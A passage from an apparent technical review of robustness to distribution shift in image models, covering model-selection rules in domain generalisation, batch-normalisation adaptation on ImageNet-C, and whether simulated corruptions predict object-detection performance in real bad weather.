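Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Accuracy on most of their benchmarks, including corruptions, renditions and sketches, rose and fell together. The exceptions were adversarial attacks and the repainted photographs of Stylized ImageNet, so networks that do better on one change of style do not always do better on another. These correlations do not account for the effect of standard accuracy, so they cannot settle the question that Taori and colleagues raised.

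*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* compares individual augmentations, and its results give less support to the idea that corruptions and changes of style are one problem. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, reduces the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 10.6%, the best result of the five augmentations tested. But it lowers accuracy on the style benchmarks, slightly on PACS (79.8% to 79.5%) and more on OfficeHome (68.2% to 63.7%). StyleAug, which repaints images in random styles, has the highest PACS accuracy, 83.7%, but leaves the CIFAR-10-C error unchanged and raises the CIFAR-100-C error from 59.1% to 70.9%. AugMix improves results on all four datasets. The corruption and style tests used different networks and training images, which may explain some of the disagreement.

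Style transfer can help against corruptions, even though StyleAug failed to. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues apply style transfer to computer-generated training images and combine this with TrivialAugment, which uses simple random operations. They report 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. They also find that stylisation combines well with some augmentations but not with others, which may explain why it helps in one training recipe and hurts in another.

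*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey of models, treats robustness to corruptions and robustness to changes of style as separate qualities. It measured 326 models on ImageNet-C and on five style datasets (renditions, sketches, stylised images, edges and silhouettes). Some training choices improve both kinds of robustness, such as fine-tuning a whole network after self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. But training only the final layer on the self-supervised features improves robustness on the five style datasets and generally reduces robustness to corruptions.

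Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy under each shift by clean accuracy, which can change whether a method appears robust. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to changes of style. In the ImageNet-R results above, the adversarially trained network has a higher error rate on renditions than the default network (68.6% against 63.9%). But its clean accuracy is also much lower, so its accuracy on renditions is 42% of its clean accuracy, compared with 39% for the default network. The default network is still the better choice for a user who needs correct answers about paintings.

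The ranking of training methods can change between test sets even within one kind of network. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers fine-tuned from a pretrained model with others trained to imitate that model. Imitation does better on renditions in all three pairs of runs, but fine-tuning does better in all three on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The ordering on natural shifts does not hold on ImageNet-C, although that comparison uses very few runs.

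## What may be known of the target: model selection and test-time adaptation

The ranking of training methods can change from one test set to another, so a researcher's choice of method or settings can depend on which images are used to compare them. In domain generalisation, researchers may not use target data. But every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and researchers cannot tell from clean images alone which values will work in fog. Some therefore check candidate models on target images. Others adapt the trained model using unlabelled target images.

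### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three selection rules and the assumption behind each.

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside some images from every source domain, pools them, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that source and target images follow similar distributions.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains one model per source domain, each time leaving that domain out and testing on it. The settings with the best average accuracy win, and a final model trains on all the sources. This assumes that source and target domains come from a common population of domains.
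- **Test-domain validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. Where researchers use it anyway, they want them to say so and to limit access to the target. In their own tests, each algorithm may query the target 20 times, once per choice of settings, and may not use it to decide when to stop training.

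Leave-one-domain-out validation is impossible with a single source, because leaving out the only domain leaves nothing to train on. Splitting the clean images into parts doesn't help, since the parts all come from the same distribution and holding one out amounts to training-domain validation.

Of the three, a single-source method can therefore use only training-domain validation without breaking the rules, and for corruptions this can select the less robust model. In the ResNet-50 results for ImageNet-R, default training was very slightly more accurate on clean images than DeepAugment combined with AugMix. Selecting on clean validation images would therefore choose default training, although the combination makes far fewer errors on ImageNet-C. Volpi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they could not tune $\gamma$ on held-out digits.

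Losing the leave-one-domain-out rule may matter less than it seems to. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a rule that takes the 16 best of 64 candidate settings by training-domain validation, then picks the one with the best leave-one-domain-out score after subtracting a penalty for uneven results across domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two new benchmarks with 14 target domains. Its average accuracy was 0.1 percentage points higher than that of training-domain validation alone (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), but it did worse on nine of the 14 targets. The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good, but it shows no reliable benefit from holding out whole domains.

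### ERM under equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test framework to measure how much domain generalisation methods gain when all methods are tuned equally. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and target domain, and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

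The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the seven collections. It also shows two results for Colored MNIST, a set of digits in which the relation between image and label differs between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same final layer works best in every domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | Best special method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
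|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No special method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of method. On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points under test-domain validation, but by only about two under leave-one-domain-out validation, and it trails slightly under training-domain validation. Reporting only the first comparison would make IRM look like a solution to the problem. IRM's small lead over ERM in the test-domain average (69.2% against 68.9%) comes entirely from Colored MNIST; on the other six collections, it averages nearly two points less than ERM.

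Except on the two digit collections, "plain" ERM in these experiments fine-tunes a ResNet-50 with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, the augmentation and the careful tuning explain why their ERM beats earlier published results, for example by scoring 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5%. They add that the same techniques might also improve competing methods.

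A more recent comparison, *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), agrees with theirs. It tests one specialised method against ERM and selects models using only source data. The method scores 0.8 to 3.0 points lower than ERM on all four benchmarks, although the paper does not claim a reliable difference after correcting for multiple tests.

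These comparisons all use several source domains. Most of the eight special methods in DomainBed work by comparing domains, and none is a single-source method like M-ADA or ACVC, which create their own extra domains. The finding therefore may not hold for single-source domain generalisation, although the 23-point gap on PACS between the ERM baselines of Cugu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues suggests that the training recipe matters there too. To measure how much of the single-source methods' advantage remains under equal tuning, someone would have to repeat the DomainBed experiment with those methods and one source domain.

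### Reserved corruptions and M-ADA's settings

ImageNet-C lets researchers tune on four extra corruptions, a compromise that PACS does not offer. This resembles leave-one-domain-out validation with artificial domains, and it depends on a similar assumption, that the extra and test corruptions are of the same kind. If an extra corruption closely resembles a test corruption, tuning on it uses some knowledge of the target.

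Qiao and colleagues test M-ADA on all nineteen corruption types of CIFAR-10-C, including these four, which leaves none held out. They chose M-ADA's settings, including $K=3$ generated domains and a weight of $\beta=2000$ on the relaxation term, by classification accuracy. They do not state, in the text or captions of the paper or its supplement, which data set they measured this accuracy on or whether the images came from the source or from a target.

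Two details suggest, but do not establish, that Qiao, Zhao and Peng tuned M-ADA on digits. They say they mainly use the digit collections for ablation studies, and the instructions in their code repository, *M ADA*, cover training on MNIST and testing on digits but not CIFAR-10-C. If they tuned on the digit targets, M-ADA's digit scores involve test-domain validation, while its corruption scores come from settings chosen on other data. If they tuned on CIFAR-10-C, the corruption scores involve test-domain validation instead. Tuning on held-out clean images of either kind would be acceptable.

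The effect on the published results is also unknown. In DomainBed, using target data to select models raised ERM's average by about two points, much less than M-ADA's 9.5-point lead over ERM at severity 5. But two points would matter in comparisons between M-ADA and its closer competitors.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues claim that work on corruptions, unlike domain generalisation, does not select models on target-like images. This accurately describes the ImageNet-C rules, but the contrast with domain generalisation is less convincing because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the same practice. The two fields' stated rules are much the same, though the corruption benchmark makes the rule easier to follow by supplying separate corruptions for validation. M-ADA's undocumented tuning shows that a paper on corruptions can still leave readers unsure whether the rule was followed.

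Some work on domain generalisation still uses test-domain validation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) adopts it while likening it to consulting an oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as more realistic, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without trying it on at least a little target data. It reports training-domain results in an appendix.

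The defence is reasonable as a description of deployment, but someone who has labelled target images can also train on them, and doing so raised M-ADA's accuracy on house numbers by almost 20 points. A comparison that allows labelled target images for model selection but not for training therefore reflects a rather unusual situation.

### Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics

A user is more likely to have unlabelled target images, since a deployed camera produces them all the time. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) uses such images without retraining and changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks contain.

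Each feature map in a network is a grid of values that responds to some pattern in the image. Batch normalisation subtracts the map's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that later layers receive values on a consistent scale. After training, the network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the clean training images, which do not match those of corrupted images.

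A simple case shows what correcting them can achieve. If a corruption turns every value $z$ of a feature map into $az+b$, with $a>0$, the new mean is $a\mu+b$ and the new standard deviation is $a\sigma$. Normalising with these gives

$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is exactly the value for the clean image. Reducing the contrast of all images by the same factor has nearly this effect on the first layer. Noise does not, because it adds a different error at every pixel, and no shift or rescaling of the whole map can remove those errors.

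With few target images, the new mean and variance are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the training statistics (subscript $s$) with those of a batch of $n$ target images (subscript $t$):

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\sigma_t^2 .$$

The number $N$ sets how many images the training statistics count for. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 on clean images and 5 in fog. With $N=16$ and a batch of eight foggy images, the mixed mean is 3, and with 48 foggy images it is 4.25. Setting $N=0$ uses only the batch statistics, and a very large $N$ gives back the original network. For small batches, Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ from the powers of two between 1 and 1,024 by the error on the four corruptions reserved for such tuning.

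The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C in per cent, where lower is better. All rows except the last use ResNet-50. Full adaptation uses $N=0$ and at least 4,096 images with the same corruption and severity.

| Training | No adaptation | Batches of 8 | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
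| Assemble Net | 52.3 | – | 50.1 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

For the network with default training, batches of eight images give 11.7 points of the 14.5-point gain if the training statistics are mixed in. Without them ($N=0$), the network needs about eight images per batch just to match its unadapted score, and 16 to 32 to get close to its best.

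With adaptation, the DeepAugment + AugMix network reaches 45.4%, almost seven points better than the 52.3% of Assemble Net, then the best ResNet-50 without adaptation. The two networks were trained differently, so this gap does not measure the effect of adaptation. Adaptation improves DeepAugment + AugMix by 8.2 points and Assemble Net by 2.2.

### A different problem from domain generalisation

In domain generalisation, the model must be finished before anyone sees the target. A fully adapted network is instead doing domain adaptation without labels, because it has used thousands of foggy images before it classifies the first one, and its prediction for each image depends on the others in the batch. Ranking its 45.4% above the 47.9% that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues list as the best ResNet-50 result would be wrong, because the other methods had no target images to use.

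Adapting to a single image ($n=1$) still counts as domain generalisation, because the network computes the statistics from the image it has to classify and uses nothing else from the target. This lowers the default network's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, which is more than a third of the gain from full adaptation.

Schneider and colleagues argue that standard scores underestimate robustness in many, though not all, applications. For example, a car's camera in a sandstorm records many images in a row in the same weather, and dirt on a lens persists from one image to the next. They do not claim to solve the stricter problem, but they want benchmarks to report scores with and without adaptation, which would at least make clear which problem a method addresses.

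Their measurements also bear on the assumption that unseen shifts lie close to the source. For each corruption, they computed a Wasserstein distance between the clean and corrupted statistics inside the network. Error rises with this distance, almost linearly within each corruption family. A line fitted to one corruption predicts accuracy on that corruption to within one or two percentage points, but a line fitted to a family's reserved corruption is off by about 5 to 15 points for the rest of the family. Distance from the source therefore helps predict accuracy, but measuring it requires target images, and the reserved corruptions are an imperfect substitute for the test corruptions.

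### When adaptation fails

ImageNet-C suits this method unusually well because every batch contains a single corruption at a single severity. Suppose half of a batch is foggy, with a feature mean of 5, and the other half is dark, with a mean of −1. The batch mean is then 2, the same as for clean images, so the correction centres neither half. Also, if the variance is 1 within each half, it is 10 for the whole batch, so normalisation shrinks the differences that later layers rely on.

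A change of weather between batches causes similar problems if the network keeps its old statistics. Schneider and colleagues took networks adapted to a corruption and tested them on clean images, and the error grew with the distance between the corrupted and clean statistics. A network adapted to thick fog will therefore be poorly suited to clear weather. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues describe a benchmark for such changing conditions, Continuously Changing Corruptions, which applies corruptions in pairs and varies their strength in a random walk. A method's score on ImageNet-C is a poor guide to its performance under these conditions.

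The mix of objects in a batch also affects the recomputed statistics. If a feature map responds to fur and a batch contains only dogs, the map's mean is high because of the dogs. Normalising with the recomputed statistics subtracts that mean, which removes part of the evidence that the pictures show dogs. This risk doesn't show up in the corruption benchmarks because they keep the class proportions of the source, but it would arise with a camera pointed at a kennel.

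The benefit also doesn't extend to every network. Schneider and colleagues found gains for all 25 ImageNet models in a standard software library, often about ten points. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, adaptation lowered the mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%. For the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it made almost no difference (51.7% before and 51.6% after), and for a larger version it raised the mCE from 45.7% to 47.3%. The Instagram collection probably includes many corrupted photographs, so the stored statistics may already reflect them. The method also requires batch-normalisation layers, which most vision transformers don't have. More recent adaptation methods for CLIP use target images in other ways, such as tuning small added layers.

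### Describing the target in words

Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, give the learner labelled images from one source and a written description of the target, such as "night-time driving in snow", but no target images. They argue that people can usually describe where they will use a model even when privacy or cost prevents them from collecting pictures there.

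Their method, STAR, has CLIP's text encoder turn the description into a list of numbers $\phi^t$. During training, it moves the features $z_i$ of each batch of source images so that their mean $\mu^z$ coincides with this list:

$$\Omega_i=(z_i-\mu^z)+\phi^t .$$

Schneider and colleagues measure the target's mean on real images, whereas STAR takes it from a text. STAR then finds the directions in which the moved features are largest, keeps half as many directions as there are features, and projects the original features onto them. The classifier trains on a blend of the projected and original features. One further loss makes the network imitate CLIP's image features, and another trains it on mixtures of original and target-oriented features.

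In the experiments, the description of the target is only the domain's name, such as "Art Painting". With PACS photographs as the source and a ResNet-18, STAR averages 60.3%, compared with 57.1% for Pro-RandConv, the best earlier method in the paper's table. On DomainNet, STAR also beats every other method listed. However, Choi and colleagues report a higher score than STAR's for Pro-RandConv, 62.9%, with the same source and type of network. STAR's average also comes from several models, each trained with the description of one target, whereas the older methods use one model for all targets.

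It is unclear how much the description contributes. Heidari and Guo removed other parts of the method one at a time, but they report no test with a wrong description or with no description. Without the loss that trains the model to imitate CLIP's image features, accuracy falls to 55.8%, below the figure they list for Pro-RandConv. CLIP's training data from the web includes paintings and sketches, so some of the gain may come from CLIP's knowledge of those styles. Training STAR for sketches with the description "photograph" would be a simple way to separate this effect from that of the description.

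Heidari and Guo test on style changes and on street scenes in bad weather, but not on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Their rule would be hard to apply meaningfully to those two benchmarks, because anyone who knows which corruption to expect can generate labelled examples with the public code.

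## Object detection in bad weather: simulated corruptions and real conditions

A good score on simulated fog may be a weak predictor of performance in real fog. Road scenes are useful for checking this because researchers have tested similar models both on street images with simulated corruptions and on photographs taken in bad weather.

The usual task is object detection, in which a detector must draw a box around each car, pedestrian or bicycle in a picture and name its class. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box is high enough. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share 0.75 of a box's area and together cover 1.25, so the IoU is 0.6. Average precision (AP) combines, for one class, the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of true objects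 that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. Some papers use an IoU threshold of 0.5, while others average the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower scores for the same detector.

### Cityscapes-C

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, each at five severities, to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from daytime and good weather. They kept the rule against training on these corruptions and supplied the same four extras for validation. The main score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is a plain average over corruption types and severities. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives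 the relative performance under corruption (rPC), the share of its performance that a detector keeps:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac15\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Faster R-CNN is a widely used detector that proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. It scores 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it keeps a third of its performance. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler photographs, it keeps 60%. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

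They also found a weak tendency on PASCAL VOC for corruptions that change the pixels more to do less damage, with a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and the share of performance kept. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels and is far more harmful. Pixel distance from the source is therefore a poor guide to how hard a corruption is for a detector.

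### The weather set and its mixed origins

Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, proposed the other test. A detector trains on clear daytime scenes and then faces four other conditions. *Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (2024) lists the number of images in each:

| Condition | Images | Origin | Real or synthetic |
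|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (source) | 19,395 for training, 8,313 held out | BDD100K | real |
| Clear night | 26,158 | BDD100K | real |
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | BDD100K | real, then altered |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | BDD100K | real, then altered |
| Fog by day | 3,775 | Foggy Cityscapes and Adverse Weather | mixed, probably mostly synthetic |

BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 driving videos. The rainy images come from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), who selected the same numbers of rainy scenes from it for *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection*. They say they also "render" these images to widen the gap between source and target, so the rain scenes are photographs with some artificial change.

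The foggy images come from Adverse Weather and Foggy Cityscapes, according to *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection by Balancing Domain Diversity and Invariance* (2025). Adverse Weather contains photographs of real conditions, while Foggy Cityscapes adds computed fog to ordinary Cityscapes images. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting for Domain Generalization Object Detection* (2026) lists 2,975 training and 500 test images in Foggy Cityscapes. If the weather set includes all 3,475, only 300 of its foggy images show real fog.

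This computed fog is more realistic than the fog in ImageNet-C, because it uses a physical model and a map of how far away each point in the scene is. In the standard optical model, a point with colour $J$ at distance $d$ appears in the image as

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. In the thickest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre. A car 10 metres away then keeps 82% of its own light, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The ImageNet-C fog ignores distance, so it can veil a near car as heavily as a distant one.

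### CD-FKD: a student that sees corrupted images

*CD-FKD* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trains on simulated corruptions and tests on the weather set, much as ACVC trains on corruptions and tests on artwork. The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Both are Faster R-CNN detectors with the same architecture, so the aim is robustness, not a smaller model.

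The teacher trains on clear daytime images, and its weights then stay fixed. During the student's training, the teacher sees each image clean and at full resolution. The student sees the same image shrunk to between 60% and 100% of its size and altered by one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at any of the five severities with equal probability. The student has to detect the objects and also produce features that resemble the teacher's:

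$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{det}}+\alpha\sum_i\big[1-\cos(F_i^{T},F_i^{S})\big]+\beta\sum_i\sum_j\big[1-\cos(O_{ij}^{T},O_{ij}^{S})\big].$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{det}}$ is the ordinary detection loss. $F_i^T$ and $F_i^S$ are the teacher's and student's features for the whole of image $i$, after the method enlarges the student's feature map to the size of the teacher's. $O_{ij}^T$ and $O_{ij}^S$ are the features inside the true box of object $j$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 1. The cosine compares only the directions of two feature vectors. If the teacher's features are (3, 4) and the student's are (6, 8), the loss is zero, even though the student's values are twice as large. If the student's are (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.04. The student can therefore respond more weakly to a faded object than the teacher does to the clear one, as long as the pattern of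 response is the same.

The table shows mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. G-NAS searches for a network architecture, UFR trains the detector to rely on causal features of a scene instead of incidental ones, and DivAlign combines selected augmentations with a loss that aligns the detector's outputs.

| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog | Average of last four |
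|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.9 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 12.1 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| Wu and Deng's method | 56.1 | 36.6 | 28.2 | 16.6 | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| UFR | 58.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 |
| G-NAS | 58.4 | 45.0 | 35.1 | 17.4 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
| DivAlign | 52.8 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| Corruption and shrinking, no distillation | 58.8 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 14.9 | 34.0 | 30.9 |
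| The same with the whole-image loss | 62.0 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 37.2 |
| CD-FKD (both feature losses) | 62.7 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 23.4 | 40.2 | 38.3 |

CD-FKD has the best average and the best score in every condition except rain at night, where DivAlign is slightly ahead. It gains 11.1 points over Faster R-CNN, but that baseline averages about one point higher in the paper's class-by-class results, which would reduce the gain to roughly ten. CD-FKD is clearly weak on motorcycles in night rain, scoring 2.1 against 9.8 for Wu and Deng's method. Lee, Shin and colleagues attribute this to confusion with bicycles.

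The ranking against older methods is less certain than the gain over the baseline, because most of the other figures come from the original papers, which used different set-ups. For example, CD-FKD's detector has a feature pyramid, which combines coarse and fine feature maps and helps with small objects. According to the code page *Single DGOD*, Wu and Deng's published detector did not have one.

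CD-FKD also improves detection on clear days, by 7.8 points, so part of its advantage in bad weather may come from being a better detector in general. It keeps 61% of its clear-day score in the other four conditions, compared with 50% for Faster R-CNN. DivAlign keeps 67%, although it finds fewer objects than CD-FKD in three of those conditions.

Corruption and shrinking account for 3.7 of the 11.1 points, and distillation adds the remaining 7.4. Only one experiment separates corruption from shrinking, and it uses the clear daytime images. The columns for small, medium and large objects use the stricter average over overlap thresholds:

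| Training | mAP, overlap 0.5 | mAP, 0.5 to 0.95 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.9 | 29.5 | 8.2 | 32.4 | 54.6 |
| CD-FKD, corruption only | 62.1 | 34.5 | 13.2 | 37.7 | 57.6 |
| CD-FKD, corruption and shrinking | 62.7 | 34.8 | 13.6 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

Shrinking adds very little here. It might matter more at night or in rain, but the weather results always vary shrinking and corruption together. Lee, Shin and colleagues also don't report results for a student that imitates the teacher on clean, full-size images, so it is hard to say how much of the 7.4 points depends on the corruptions and how much would come from distillation alone.

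They describe the corruptions as independent of the target domains. That is doubtful for fog, since fog is one of the 15 corruptions and most of the foggy test images probably contain simulated fog too. But the gain is smallest in fog (8.1 points) and largest in rain at dusk (14.4 points), even though ImageNet-C has no rain and its brightness corruption lightens images. Direct overlap between training and test conditions evidently doesn't explain most of the improvement.

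### One method on both tests

*Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tests one method, OA-DG, which adapts AugMix to detection, on both Cityscapes-C and the weather set. AugMix can move an object away from its labelled box or blur its outline, and it lowers the score on clean Cityscapes images from 42.2 to 39.5. OA-DG applies different operations to objects, background and random patches, and moves objects only within their own boxes. When an object is hard to distinguish from its surroundings, OA-DG blends in more of the original image so that the object does not disappear.

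The method adds two further losses to the augmentation. One rewards consistent predictions, as in AugMix. The other pulls together the features of objects from the same class but keeps those of background regions apart, because a background region may contain part of a car or a person. On Cityscapes-C, the augmentation alone raises the average from 15.4 to 20.8, and adding the losses raises it to 21.8.

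| Test | Detector | Source images | Shifted images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | Faster R-CNN | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36% |
| Cityscapes-C | OA-DG | 43.4 | 21.8 | 50% |
| Weather set | Faster R-CNN | 48.1 | 26.2 | 54% |
| Weather set | OA-DG | 55.8 | 31.8 | 57% |

The gains of 6.4 and 5.6 points are on different scales. The weather set conventionally uses an overlap threshold of 0.5, while Cityscapes-C averages over stricter thresholds. The detectors also have different feature-extracting backbones, ResNet-50 for Cityscapes-C and ResNet-101 for the weather set.

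The two benchmarks differ more clearly in where the gains occur. On Cityscapes-C, nearly all of the improvement is on corrupted images, and the share of performance kept under corruption rises by 14 percentage points. On the weather set, OA-DG improves more on clear days (7.7 points) than in the other conditions, and the share of performance kept in those conditions hardly changes. Taken at face value, these results show that OA-DG makes a detector more robust to simulated corruption, but that in real weather it improves detection overall without making it more robust to the conditions.

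That conclusion depends on the baseline, however. The Faster R-CNN of Lee, Shin and colleagues, also with a ResNet-101, scores 54.9 on clear days and 27.2 in the other conditions. OA-DG would gain 0.9 points over that detector on clear days and 4.6 in the other conditions, which is much closer to the Cityscapes-C pattern. OA-DG shows some benefit on the weather set with either baseline, but it is unclear whether this is a gain in robustness without a baseline from the same training run.

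*Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (2024) also uses both tests. Its detector trains on generated images of clear nights, rain and fog, which are also the conditions in the weather set, so the paper gives weaker evidence about whether a method can handle conditions that nobody anticipated.

### What changes besides the image

Like ImageNet-C, Cityscapes-C has a clean copy of every corrupted image, which isolates the effect of the corruption. The weather set has no such pairs for rain or night.

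Faster R-CNN scores 54.9 on clear BDD100K scenes and 32.1 in fog, but the fall may come partly from a change of dataset, because most of the foggy scenes come from Cityscapes, which was recorded in other cities with another camera. If the same detector scored a hypothetical 40 on the clear versions of those Cityscapes scenes, the change of dataset would account for 14.9 points of the fall and the fog for only 7.9. Anyone could measure the real figure, because the clear versions exist.

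When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K scenes, it kept 99% of its score on scenes labelled "rainy", but they warn that many of these show only wet roads. On the weather set's scenes of rain at dusk, which also come from BDD100K, Faster R-CNN keeps 51%. The lower light, the rendering and the choice of scenes could all contribute to the difference, so the weather set's low rain scores do not measure the effect of rain on a detector.

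The objects in the pictures also differ between weather conditions. *XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,010 real images of seven kinds of extreme weather. Cars make up 85% of the labelled objects in snow but 38% in floods, where 32% are people. The average bounding box covers 2.1% of the picture in snow and 5.9% in wildfires. Some of this reflects where the pictures came from, which included photo archives and dashboard cameras, but the differences affect a detector's score whatever their cause. In the clear daytime results above, Faster R-CNN scores 8.2 on small objects and 54.6 on large ones, so a target domain with more distant cars would lower its score even if every picture were sharp. Size alone does not determine the score, though, since one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues trained on all seven conditions does worst on wildfires (17.9), where the boxes are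 largest.

The labels also differ. For XWOD, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to mark only objects they could confidently recognise and to leave out heavily obscured ones. In Cityscapes-C, a car keeps its box even if noise hides it completely, and the detector loses points for missing it. Real-weather tests with labelling rules like XWOD's therefore penalise detectors less for missing obscured objects.

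ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, pairs its images with clear-weather images of the same places. Comparing them controls for location, but not for the vehicles and people present.

### Do simulated corruptions predict real performance?

Michaelis and colleagues compared Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary images, on images repainted in the style of random paintings, and on both together. The table gives mAP over the stricter thresholds. The detectors in the first three columns were trained on Cityscapes, and those in the remaining columns were trained on clear or daytime BDD100K scenes.

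| Training images | Cityscapes-C | Thin computed fog | Thick computed fog | Real clear weather | Real "rainy" | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 30.2 | 18.7 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 26.2 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

They conclude that performance on simulated corruptions predicts performance in natural conditions. The combined training supports this, since it performs best in every shifted condition. But it gains only 0.4 to 1.0 points in real rain, snow and darkness, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C and 7.5 in thick simulated fog.

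The detector trained with only repainted images beats ordinary training on Cityscapes-C but loses to it by about five to seven points in all three real conditions. Repainting greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, and in the computed fog its benefit outweighs that loss only when the fog is thick. The real conditions in BDD100K are mild enough for clean accuracy to matter more. A benchmark that averages over severe corruptions can therefore favour a detector that does worse on roads where conditions are usually moderate.

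A larger comparison covers semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on Cityscapes and compared their scores on Cityscapes-C at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC. These are the correlations across models:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
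|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

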